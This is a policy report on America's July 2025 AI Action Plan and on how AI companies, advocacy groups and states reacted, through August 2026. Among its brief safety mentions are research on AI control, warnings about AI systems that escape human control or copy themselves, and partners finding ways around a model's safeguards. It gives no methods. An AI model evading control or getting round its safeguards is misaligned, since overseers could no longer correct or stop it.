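# How AI companies, civil society and US states reacted to America's AI Action Plan

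## What the plan proposed and what force it had

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which President Donald Trump's administration released on 23 July 2025, is a 28-page list of recommendations for federal policy on artificial intelligence. It treats AI as a race for global dominance, chiefly with China, and mainly recommends that the government cut regulation, help companies build data centres and promote American systems abroad.

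The plan grew out of an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed three days after taking office. He had already rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and he now told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "AI dominance". He also gave the holders of three White House posts 180 days to write an action plan. When the plan came out in July, they were Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, who also heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. All three signed its introduction.

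Dean Ball, then a policy adviser at OSTP, did much of the drafting, and the interview series Statecraft credits him as the plan's "organizing author". He joined the office in mid-April 2025 and left in August, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP Returns to FAI*. The administration also had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Ball later took a job at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), but this was ten months after he left government, so it is poor evidence that the company influenced the text.

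The plan has three "pillars". The innovation pillar covers deregulation, freely downloadable models, scientific research, worker training and the use of AI by government and the military. The infrastructure pillar covers permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and secure data centres. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, chip controls and the testing of AI for national security risks. The White House announcement put the number of recommendations at "over 90", according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), while later auditors counted 103.

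### Recommendations and commands

Law firms differed from the start on what to call the plan's proposals. Two days after publication, McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) described them as "nonbinding policy goals", while Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) called them "policy directives". The plan's own term is "policy recommendations". McDermott's description is legally more accurate, because the plan changed no statute and placed no duty on any company or state. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the plan as "enacted" in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which can only mean that the White House issued it.

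Akin's word is partly right politically, though, because most of the recommendations name a federal agency to carry them out, most of those agencies answer to the president, and Kratsios expected the agencies to finish within six to twelve months.

The commands came in three executive orders that Trump signed on the same day, with deadlines attached.

| Subject of the order | Who had to act | Task | Time allowed |
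|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality in federal purchasing | White House budget office | Issue guidance to agencies | 120 days |
| | All agencies | Adopt procedures for checking purchases | 90 days after the guidance |
| Permits for data centres | Relevant agencies | List existing exemptions from environmental review | 10 days |
| | Environmental Protection Agency | Write guidance on reusing polluted sites | 180 days |
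| | Army | Review nationwide permits for work in waters | 180 days |
| Exports of American AI | Commerce Department | Set up an export programme | 90 days |

Even these orders bind only the federal government. Each ends with standard language that makes it subject to existing law and available funding and gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. In July 2025, no order backed the plan's proposals on state AI laws or research on AI risks, two of the subjects that drew the most reaction.

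### State laws and the defeated moratorium

The plan's passage on state law followed a fight in Congress over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Earlier in 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* explains that Senate rules keep provisions that are mainly about non-budget policy out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband programme. Opponents feared that states could lose much more than the additional funds. Senator Maria Cantwell's side put the money at stake at $42 billion in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming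 99-1 Vote*.

Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the measure. Some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI rules, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned it and joined Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the provision. The Senate struck it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

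The 99-1 margin overstates the agreement. Only Thom Tillis voted no, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was plainly lost. Cantwell still wanted a federal framework for AI, but one that protected consumers, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the responsible House committee, promised to keep working for preemption. The vote was also a defeat for the White House. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) noted that the pause had been backed by both Kratsios and Sacks, who signed the plan three weeks later.

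In the plan, the White House argued that the federal government should not let AI-related federal money go "toward states with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". It added in the same sentence that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much.

The funding recommendation itself uses neither "burdensome" nor "prudent". It would have the White House budget office work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related funding programmes, meaning those in which the agency has some choice over who gets the money. As far as existing law allows, the agencies would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit an award if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding". This test is narrower than the rhetoric above it, since it depends on whether a rule would hamper a particular grant.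 It is also loose, because the plan does not define "AI-related", list offending laws or provide a procedure for a state to contest a finding.

Many readers saw the clause as an attempt to revive the moratorium. The National Law Review called it a "second bite at the apple". In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the administration was now using federal money to seek an effect similar to the moratorium's. He added that the deterrent would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related", and he expected the sums to grow as agencies adopted more AI. The clause most resembles Cruz's version of the moratorium, which also worked through funding. But Cruz's version would have been a statute with a fixed term and a known amount of money, whereas the clause left agencies to decide everything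 grant by grant.

The plan also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The recommendation was only for a study, but a finding of interference could become the first step in a claim that federal communications law overrides the state rules.

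When Trump launched the plan, he took positions that it does not contain. Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We need one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states." The plan contains no such standard, and only Congress could have supplied a general one. The plan is also silent on whether developers must pay for the works they train on, but Trump told the same audience that paying for everything was "not doable", as Brookings recorded. Some of the reactions to "the plan" are therefore reactions to the speech. The funding idea did not become a presidential order until December 2025, when Trump signed one that tied some grants to state AI laws and set up federal challenges to those laws.

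### Neutrality in federal purchasing

The plan also addressed the political leanings of AI systems. It recommended that the government contract with developers of frontier large language models, the most capable of the systems behind chatbots, only if their products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling AI risks.

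Trump ordered agencies to carry out the plan's purchasing item in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the neutrality order. The order covers every large language model an agency buys, whereas the plan's wording covered only frontier models. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

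That last exception softens the rule a good deal. The order tells the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), specifications or test results. Officials should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where practicable. They may also exempt national security systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

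Caleb Withers, also writing for CNAS, thought the word "top-down" was important because a ban on deliberate steering would not cover political tendencies that a model picks up from its training data without anyone intending it. But civil servants would still have to tell the two apart, which Withers thought would be hard.

### Data centres, exports and chips

The White House's plan recommended new exemptions from environmental review for data centres, federal land for building them, and wider use of FAST-41, a process that publishes timetables for large projects and coordinates their permits. Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) directed agencies to act on all three. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet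 secretaries designates it. The order adds financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also creates a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a full environmental review.

The plan sought to expand some AI exports and restrict others. It recommended selling the "full AI technology stack", from chips and models to applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American alliance. It also recommended tightening export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, chiefly to China. Officials were to explore location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling, extend controls to components of chip-making machines, and press allies to adopt matching rules, possibly using tariffs.

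Only the plan's proposals to promote AI exports, not those to restrict them, received an executive order. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) created a programme in which groups of companies propose complete AI packages for particular countries, and selected groups get priority access to federal financing. Proposals must comply with existing export controls, but the order adds no new ones. Janet Egan of CNAS contrasted this approach with that of the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on restricting chip exports.

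### Research and testing on AI risks

In the plan, the White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to trust where lives are at stake. It recommended that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), AI control methods, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail.

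The plan would give most testing of advanced AI models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI would test whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and would check Chinese models for security flaws and censorship. It would test American models "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan would not require developers to submit models for testing or to withhold from release any that did badly.

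The plan's firmest language is on biology. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

### What agencies had done by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan. It found that as of 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan's publication, the administration had completed 7 and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on another 9, and the remaining 33 were not publicly verifiable.

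A rating of "completed" means that an agency produced the public document or programme the plan asked for, though it may have changed little outside government. Recommendations rated "not publicly verifiable" may still have been carried out, since some of the work may be secret. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. CAISI had published evaluations of several models, but the public record did not show how agencies used them. The export programme had drawn 78 applications, and the Commerce Department had not publicly named any chosen package. Data-centre projects had entered the faster permit process, but there was no proof yet that waits were shorter. On DNA screening, the auditors found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement the plan called for.

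### Evidence of where each body stood

Companies, advocacy groups and states made their positions known before the plan was published, when it came out and afterwards. Their requests before July 2025 show their priorities, but these were starting positions for negotiation, and nobody writing one had seen the plan. Statements issued on publication respond to the text or to Trump's speech, but they are short, public and written to please particular audiences. A company may want federal contracts and permits, an advocacy group may want to rouse its supporters, and either may avoid mentioning an awkward provision. Later conduct, such as passing a law or going to court, takes more effort than a press release and is harder to fake. But it has many causes, and a state that passed an AI law in 2026 may not have been considering the plan at all.

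## AI companies' requests before the plan and statements after it

OSTP invited universities, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments to comment on the plan. It stopped taking public comments on 15 March 2025 and published them the following month (White House, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made their filings public, so readers can compare their March requests with the White House's July recommendations. Two days after the deadline, Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Meta had not publicised its proposals. Microsoft had by then published only a blog post on chip exports.

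All three companies used the new administration's language. OpenAI opened with a line from Trump's January order, Google quoted Vice President Vance, and Anthropic wrote about strengthening American "dominance". This language is weak evidence of what the companies believed, and their specific requests are better evidence because they differed.

### Three filings beside the plan

Anthropic (2025) sent its filing on 6 March. OpenAI's filing, signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) followed a week later.

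| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | The plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Protection from state frontier-safety rules for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | No request | Funding clause, but no preemption |
| Export controls | Looser for friendly countries, strict for China | Lighter burden on US cloud companies | Tighter, including on Nvidia's H20 chip | More exports to allies, tighter enforcement, nothing specific on the H20 |
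| Copyright | Defend training as fair use | Defend fair use and data-mining exceptions | No request | Nothing |
| Energy | Transmission law and zones with faster permits | Transmission and permitting reform | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027, faster permits | Faster permits and federal land, no gigawatt target |
| Model testing | Voluntary, through one federal office | Voluntary, led by the Commerce Department | Federal testing capacity now, compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Testing by CAISI in partnership with developers, no compulsion |

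OpenAI's first request concerned state law. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He proposed that companies that voluntarily shared information with the Commerce Department and let the government test their models should get easier routes to federal contracts, classified intelligence about threats, and protection from state rules on frontier model safety. His example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Meyer concluded that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, but Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. The White House therefore could not have granted preemption through the plan. The plan's funding clause puts pressure on states, but it does not protect companies from state laws already in force.

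OpenAI's Lehane argued that training a model on published works is covered by fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The only support OpenAI got on copyright was Trump's remarks at the plan's launch.

OpenAI wanted looser export controls for some countries and tighter ones for China. It asked to keep the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on buying advanced chips, but to move more countries into the top tier. For China, it suggested extending controls to the chips needed to run models on a large scale and to components used in making advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, so the first request was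 moot before the plan came out. The plan's proposal to control components of chip-making machines is similar to OpenAI's suggestion on components.

Google asked for preemption more directly, without offering a voluntary scheme in exchange, and also wanted a national approach to privacy law. It said the diffusion rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, though it supported more resources for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. It also proposed that a company's home government test its most capable models and that other countries accept the results instead of running their own tests. Google opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, and it argued that developers should not be held responsible for their customers' misuse of a model. The plan placed no disclosure duty on developers, which suited Google, but it did not change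 liability under state law.

Anthropic asked for more government involvement than the other two. It reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. It wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under Biden, and to give testers classified computing facilities. It also said that if testing produced evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. The White House recommended a large testing role for CAISI, the institute's successor, but did not propose a way to make tests compulsory.

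Anthropic's export requests were also the strictest. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because it feared smuggling. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

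Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all asked for faster permits and easier government purchasing of AI, and the White House recommended both. This is weak evidence that they influenced the plan, because much of the industry wanted the same things and Anthropic itself credited Trump with making energy supply a priority from his first day. The companies did less well with their more distinctive requests, which are a better test of influence. Google asked for home-government testing, Anthropic for compulsory tests and OpenAI for protection from state law, but none of these appeared in the plan as the companies had framed them.

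### What the companies said in July

OpenAI publicly praised the plan, but briefly. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that it would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to a news article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's request for comment. The post does not show what OpenAI thought of the plan's omissions on copyright and preemption.

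Google appears to have made no public statement of its own on the finished plan. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, applauded the plan "overall", according to Tech Brew (2025). But a trade group's position is a compromise among its members, so its praise can't be taken as Google's view.

Anthropic published the fullest response. It welcomed the permitting proposals, worker retraining, the continuation of a programme that gives academics access to computing power, and research on interpretability, control and robustness. It also welcomed CAISI's continued testing of models and urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI. Anthropic claimed some credit for the plan, writing that many recommendations "reflect" its filing. That claim calls for some caution, because Anthropic described the plan's proposal to remove obstacles to federal AI adoption in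 almost exactly the words of its own March request.

Anthropic had two main complaints besides the H20. It wanted the government to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. In March it had asked officials only to encourage companies to share such information. Anthropic also continued to oppose stopping states from acting "if the federal government fails to act", though it shared the administration's worry about a patchwork of state rules and preferred a single national standard. Its March filing had not discussed state laws. It probably raised them now because of the fight over the moratorium, which took place between the two documents.

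The other large companies gave shorter statements, mostly on the parts of the plan closest to their business:

- Meta's Joel Kaplan called the plan a "bold step" towards the right regulatory environment and mentioned the company's spending on data centres.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, welcomed it as a "positive step toward removing regulatory barriers".
- Amazon said it was working at state and federal level for "consistent standards", which stops short of asking Washington to override the states.
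- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in support at the launch, as did Lisa Su of the rival chipmaker AMD, according to press reports.
- Microsoft had asked in March for more countries in the diffusion rule's top tier and for stronger enforcement against the resale of computing time to Chinese companies. It does not seem to have given a detailed public verdict on the plan.

Investors and trade groups were blunter about state law. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Axios that a "50-state patchwork" could kill innovation and favour large companies over start-ups. The US Chamber of Commerce praised the plan for "fixing" a landscape of conflicting state laws, although the plan's funding recommendation could do much less than that.

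### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to fall within earlier American export limits. In March, Anthropic asked the administration to place the chip under export controls. The administration restricted sales in April, then reversed that decision in July, shortly before publishing the plan.

Anthropic's case against the reversal is based on how models use computing power. Developers have long improved models by using more of it in training. Newer "reasoning" models also do better with more computing power during inference, when they are working on an answer. To generate each piece of an answer, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory. Its speed at inference therefore often depends more on its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data to and from memory) than on how many calculations it can do per second.

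The H20's raw computing power is unremarkable, and Anthropic conceded that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei makes chips with more. But Anthropic wrote that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei was struggling to produce its own chips in volume, a point on which it could cite testimony by two administration officials. Selling the H20 would therefore give Chinese companies a capability they could not get at home. In its March filing, Anthropic had added that the chip could also help with training, since developers now improve models partly by having them generate many answers and reinforcing the good ones.

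Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling Nvidia's chips to China as a way to keep Chinese developers building their software around American technology and to preserve Nvidia's revenue. Without those chips, they argued, the developers would turn to Huawei and help it catch up. Lutnick also stressed that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best products.

Anthropic replied to the dependence argument in one sentence, writing that chip exports would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its quest for self-reliance. The central open question is whether the computing power China gains now outweighs any delay to its own chip industry. The bandwidth argument does not settle this. It explains why Chinese companies would want the H20, but Nvidia's case also requires them to want it, since a chip they didn't need would not keep them on American technology. Both companies have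 a financial interest in the answer, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

The plan did not resolve the dispute over H20 sales. Anthropic quoted the plan's statement that denying adversaries advanced computing power is a matter of national security, and argued that controls on the H20 followed from it. The White House had published the plan in the same month that it cleared the way for the sales.

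### How the White House edited the praise

The day after the launch, the White House press office collected about 50 endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. They came from technology companies, beverage makers, estate agents and coal producers. Many praised the parts of the plan that helped their own members. The National Mining Association read it as recognition that coal plants are "essential to U.S. AI leadership". The page opens with a quotation from Huang about Trump that does not mention the plan.

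Anthropic's entry on the page quotes the opening of its statement and the closing paragraphs, with an ellipsis replacing the middle. The omitted text begins with a sentence calling strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps", and it includes the passages on state laws and the H20. The entry still mentions "maintaining strong export controls" and catastrophic risks. Readers of the page would therefore learn that Anthropic cared about export controls, but not that it had objected to anything the administration had done.

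Axios's round-up of reactions quoted only the sentence that the White House had cut from Anthropic's statement. Axios readers therefore saw the company as a critic of looser export controls, while the White House page showed it as a supporter of the plan. Both quotations were accurate, but neither conveyed Anthropic's whole position.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no entries on the page. This does not show that they disagreed with the plan, since Lehane's post was similar to the entries that do appear there.

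### Unease about the neutrality order

The neutrality order applied to the companies' own products, and they said much less about it than about the plan. The day after Trump signed it, OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the order, according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report. Microsoft declined to comment. xAI pointed to its praise for the wider announcements and did not answer a question about its chatbot, Grok. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately respond. Failing to respond within a day is weak evidence of caution, but all these companies had reason to be careful. xAI had recently announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic won a defence agreement of the same size that month.

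The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a regional trade group, praised much of the plan but spoke more freely about the order. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the group told Axios that the order's language was "ambiguous" and did not help companies trying to comply. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) called the neutrality requirement a "time bomb" for the industry.

Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, disagreed. He told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch" because companies need only disclose how they deliberately steer their models. The order's disclosure option supports his reading and helps explain how OpenAI could claim to comply before seeing any guidance. But the option does not remove Leroe-Muñoz's worry about how officials might later interpret the wording.

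On the day of the launch, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, urging each to "fight this unconstitutional executive order", which he thought violated the companies' free-speech rights (Markey, 2025). No reply from any of the six appears to be public. His letters to Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were nearly identical, asked no questions and set no deadline for a reply, so a company could ignore them without refusing anything.

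Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it accommodated the order. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, its chief executive, Amodei (2025), answered claims in October that the company's models were unusually biased. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an Anthropic model less politically biased than most major rivals. He also described political neutrality as the company's goal and did not challenge the order.

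### After the launch

Amodei's October statement otherwise kept to Anthropic's July position. He wrote it to rebut what he called inaccurate claims about the company's policies, so he had reason to stress agreement with the administration, and he recalled that Anthropic had "publicly praised" the plan. But he also defended the company's opposition to the moratorium, which he said would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. He still preferred a national standard. Because Congress had not passed one, Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. That support is stronger evidence of Anthropic's position than the July statement, because the law binds Anthropic itself.

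Amodei was also consistent on chips, arguing that filling Chinese data centres with American chips would threaten the US lead more than a state law that applied only to the largest companies would. He said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

Anthropic's relations with the administration then broke down over a different issue. By March 2026 the government had designated the company a supply chain risk after it resisted a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The office said the demand included use for surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's praise for the plan evidently did little to protect it, but the dispute is not evidence that the praise was insincere.

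OpenAI sent OSTP a new list of requests in October 2025. Lehane (2025) was "pleased" with the plan's recognition of AI's importance and supported its workforce policies. His main request was now for more electricity. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and he proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. The plan had set no such target, so OpenAI was asking the administration to go further in a direction it had already chosen. The four headline recommendations covered manufacturing, energy, workers and national security. They did not include preemption, OpenAI's first request in March. This was a change of emphasis but does not show that OpenAI had dropped the request.

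Both October documents predate the December 2025 order, so they don't show how either company responded once the administration began to challenge state laws directly. xAI gave clearer evidence of its position by suing over Colorado's AI law. The lawsuit is consistent with the company's enthusiasm in July for removing regulatory barriers, but a company can oppose one state's law without supporting a federal standard to replace it.

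## Public statements by safety and civil-rights groups

Groups that work mainly on the dangers of highly capable AI were relieved by the plan, because they had expected the White House to ignore those dangers. Most civil-rights, consumer and digital-rights groups were hostile to it, because it offered little on the harms they work on and put pressure on states that had passed laws against those harms. Both camps objected to the funding clause.

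### Relief among the safety groups

*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the newsletter Transformer from the week of the launch, quoted people from three safety groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said parts of it were a "step in the right direction", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. The article said expectations had been "rock bottom", so the three were partly comparing the plan with what they had feared.

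Four provisions drew the most praise: research on interpretability, control and robustness; CAISI's continued role in testing; location checks on exported chips; and screening of DNA orders. Senator Tom Cotton was already citing the location checks in support of his Chip Security Act, and the DNA proposal surprised many people. Safety groups were also glad that the White House had not proposed a full moratorium on state laws.

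MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed seven ARI proposals that appear in the plan, including export controls, biosecurity, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and testing for national security risks. As with Anthropic's similar claim, the overlap does not prove influence. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also welcomed CAISI's testing role, along with the proposals to secure data centres and share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

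FLI's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) had proposed a moratorium on developing AI systems that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. FLI also wanted a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI. The White House adopted neither idea. Kleinman called the plan "at best a start" and a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control, the risk that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system.

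The second complaint was that companies still had no duty to test their models. Carson accurately described the plan as combining more oversight with a "hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, published by his organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a less accurate comparison between the proposed system of evaluations and the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. A drug company cannot sell a new drug without approval, but the plan left developers free to release models that nobody outside the company had tested.

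ARI also opposed the pressure on states, at least without adequate federal safeguards. MacKenzie wrote that the plan told agencies to "disallow" AI-related funding for states with AI regulations, which overstates the funding clause. In the longer analysis, ARI also worried that officials might use vague neutrality rules against legitimate ethical safeguards, and that the push for exports might put more Nvidia H20 chips in Chinese hands.

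### The safety provisions a year later

CAISI continued to test models. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, it had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, of Kimi K3's abilities in cyberattack and defence. All three models are Chinese, and CAISI was supposed to examine Chinese models under the plan, so this work carries out part of it. But the public learns nothing from these evaluations about the American frontier models that were also supposed to be tested. CAISI may be testing those privately.

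In June 2026, the US government used a temporary export control to limit non-US persons' access to a new Anthropic system after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards. The control applied only to that system and did not create the general testing requirement for developers that safety groups wanted.

The DNA proposal has produced less. A 2024 framework still requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. As of August 2026, there was no public record of the tougher enforcement the White House had wanted, and the Wilson Center found no sign of the proposed way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. It also found that the administration had not yet made major revisions to Biden-era controls on advanced chips, which suggests that the location checks had not become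 a general rule.

### Objections from civil-rights and consumer groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) questioned the president's legal authority to press states over their AI laws. It also criticized the proposal to delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate from NIST's risk framework. Cody Venzke, the ACLU's senior policy counsel, said the deletions "could preclude AI developers from considering discriminatory and unfair harms". That is too strong, because the framework is voluntary and developers can test for discrimination regardless of what is in it. The deletions could still matter to a company that tests for bias only because the framework recommends it.

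The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil-rights coalition, treated bias as a product defect. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of its technology centre said that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. Her examples of failure were higher health care costs, refused home loans and qualified applicants turned away from jobs. She also said the plan recommended removing "any federal safeguards" against misinformation, discrimination and climate impacts. That would be a much broader change than deleting words from a voluntary guide. She asked Congress to require regular audits and ban discriminatory algorithms, and urged companies to adopt the coalition's own guidelines without waiting for a law.

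Another civil-rights group, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), was more favourable, commending what it saw as the plan's priorities on consumer protection, local job training and energy supply. But it opposed the neutrality order, arguing that training data reflects past discrimination and that developers must test and train their models not to repeat it. It also wanted state AI laws left alone and warned that data centres could pollute poor neighbourhoods or compete with them for power and water.

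Color Of Change (2025), a racial justice organisation, made data centres a central complaint. Its interim director, Portia Allen-Kyle, called polluting facilities built in Black neighbourhoods without consent "environmental racism". She asked Congress to require community consent for such projects, as well as bias audits and penalties. The consent requirement would be hard to reconcile with the plan's faster permits.

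The NAACP, the country's best-known Black civil-rights organisation, appears to have made no statement on the plan itself, but it later took positions on the related issues of data centres and state authority. In September, the NAACP (2025) and environmental justice advocates published principles for companies building data centres in communities of colour, including a demand for community-owned renewable energy. In December, the NAACP (2025) joined the Climate Justice Alliance in condemning that month's order.

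The White House told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to review enforcement actions from the Biden years and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) warned that a broad reading of this instruction would put business interests ahead of consumer protection. Much of the argument over state laws was about what states might do next, but this warning was about penalties and restrictions already in force. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made a similar complaint about the FTC, though most critics missed the issue.

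Consumer Reports, a product-testing and consumer advocacy group, objected that the funding clause was vague. Its policy analyst Grace Gedye said states could not tell which laws counted as "burdensome" or which funds were at risk, in a statement collected in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025). Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, as saying the plan would leave both states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". This is one of the few objections from these groups that a company might share.

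CDT's main statement mixed criticism with praise. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth" and saw no reason to weaken NIST's framework. But he praised the plan's support for openly released models, AI evaluations and the security of AI systems. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* criticised the plan's lack of vision but credited it with "small steps in the right direction" on evaluations, research and open-source models.

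CDT and Public Knowledge welcomed some of the same proposals as the safety groups, and ARI shared CDT's concern about state laws and neutrality. The groups differed mostly in how much weight they gave each part. Research on control was a real gain for organisations worried about a future model that nobody can control, but it did little to offset the threat to state laws for organisations that handle complaints about biased lending or hiring.

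### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its plan, a coalition launched a rival called the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute listed more than 90 members, including the Service Employees International Union and other unions, environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth, and CDT, EPIC, Color Of Change and Public Knowledge. The coalition later passed 100 signatories, according to Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*. The launch list does not include the ACLU or any of the three safety groups that spoke to Transformer.

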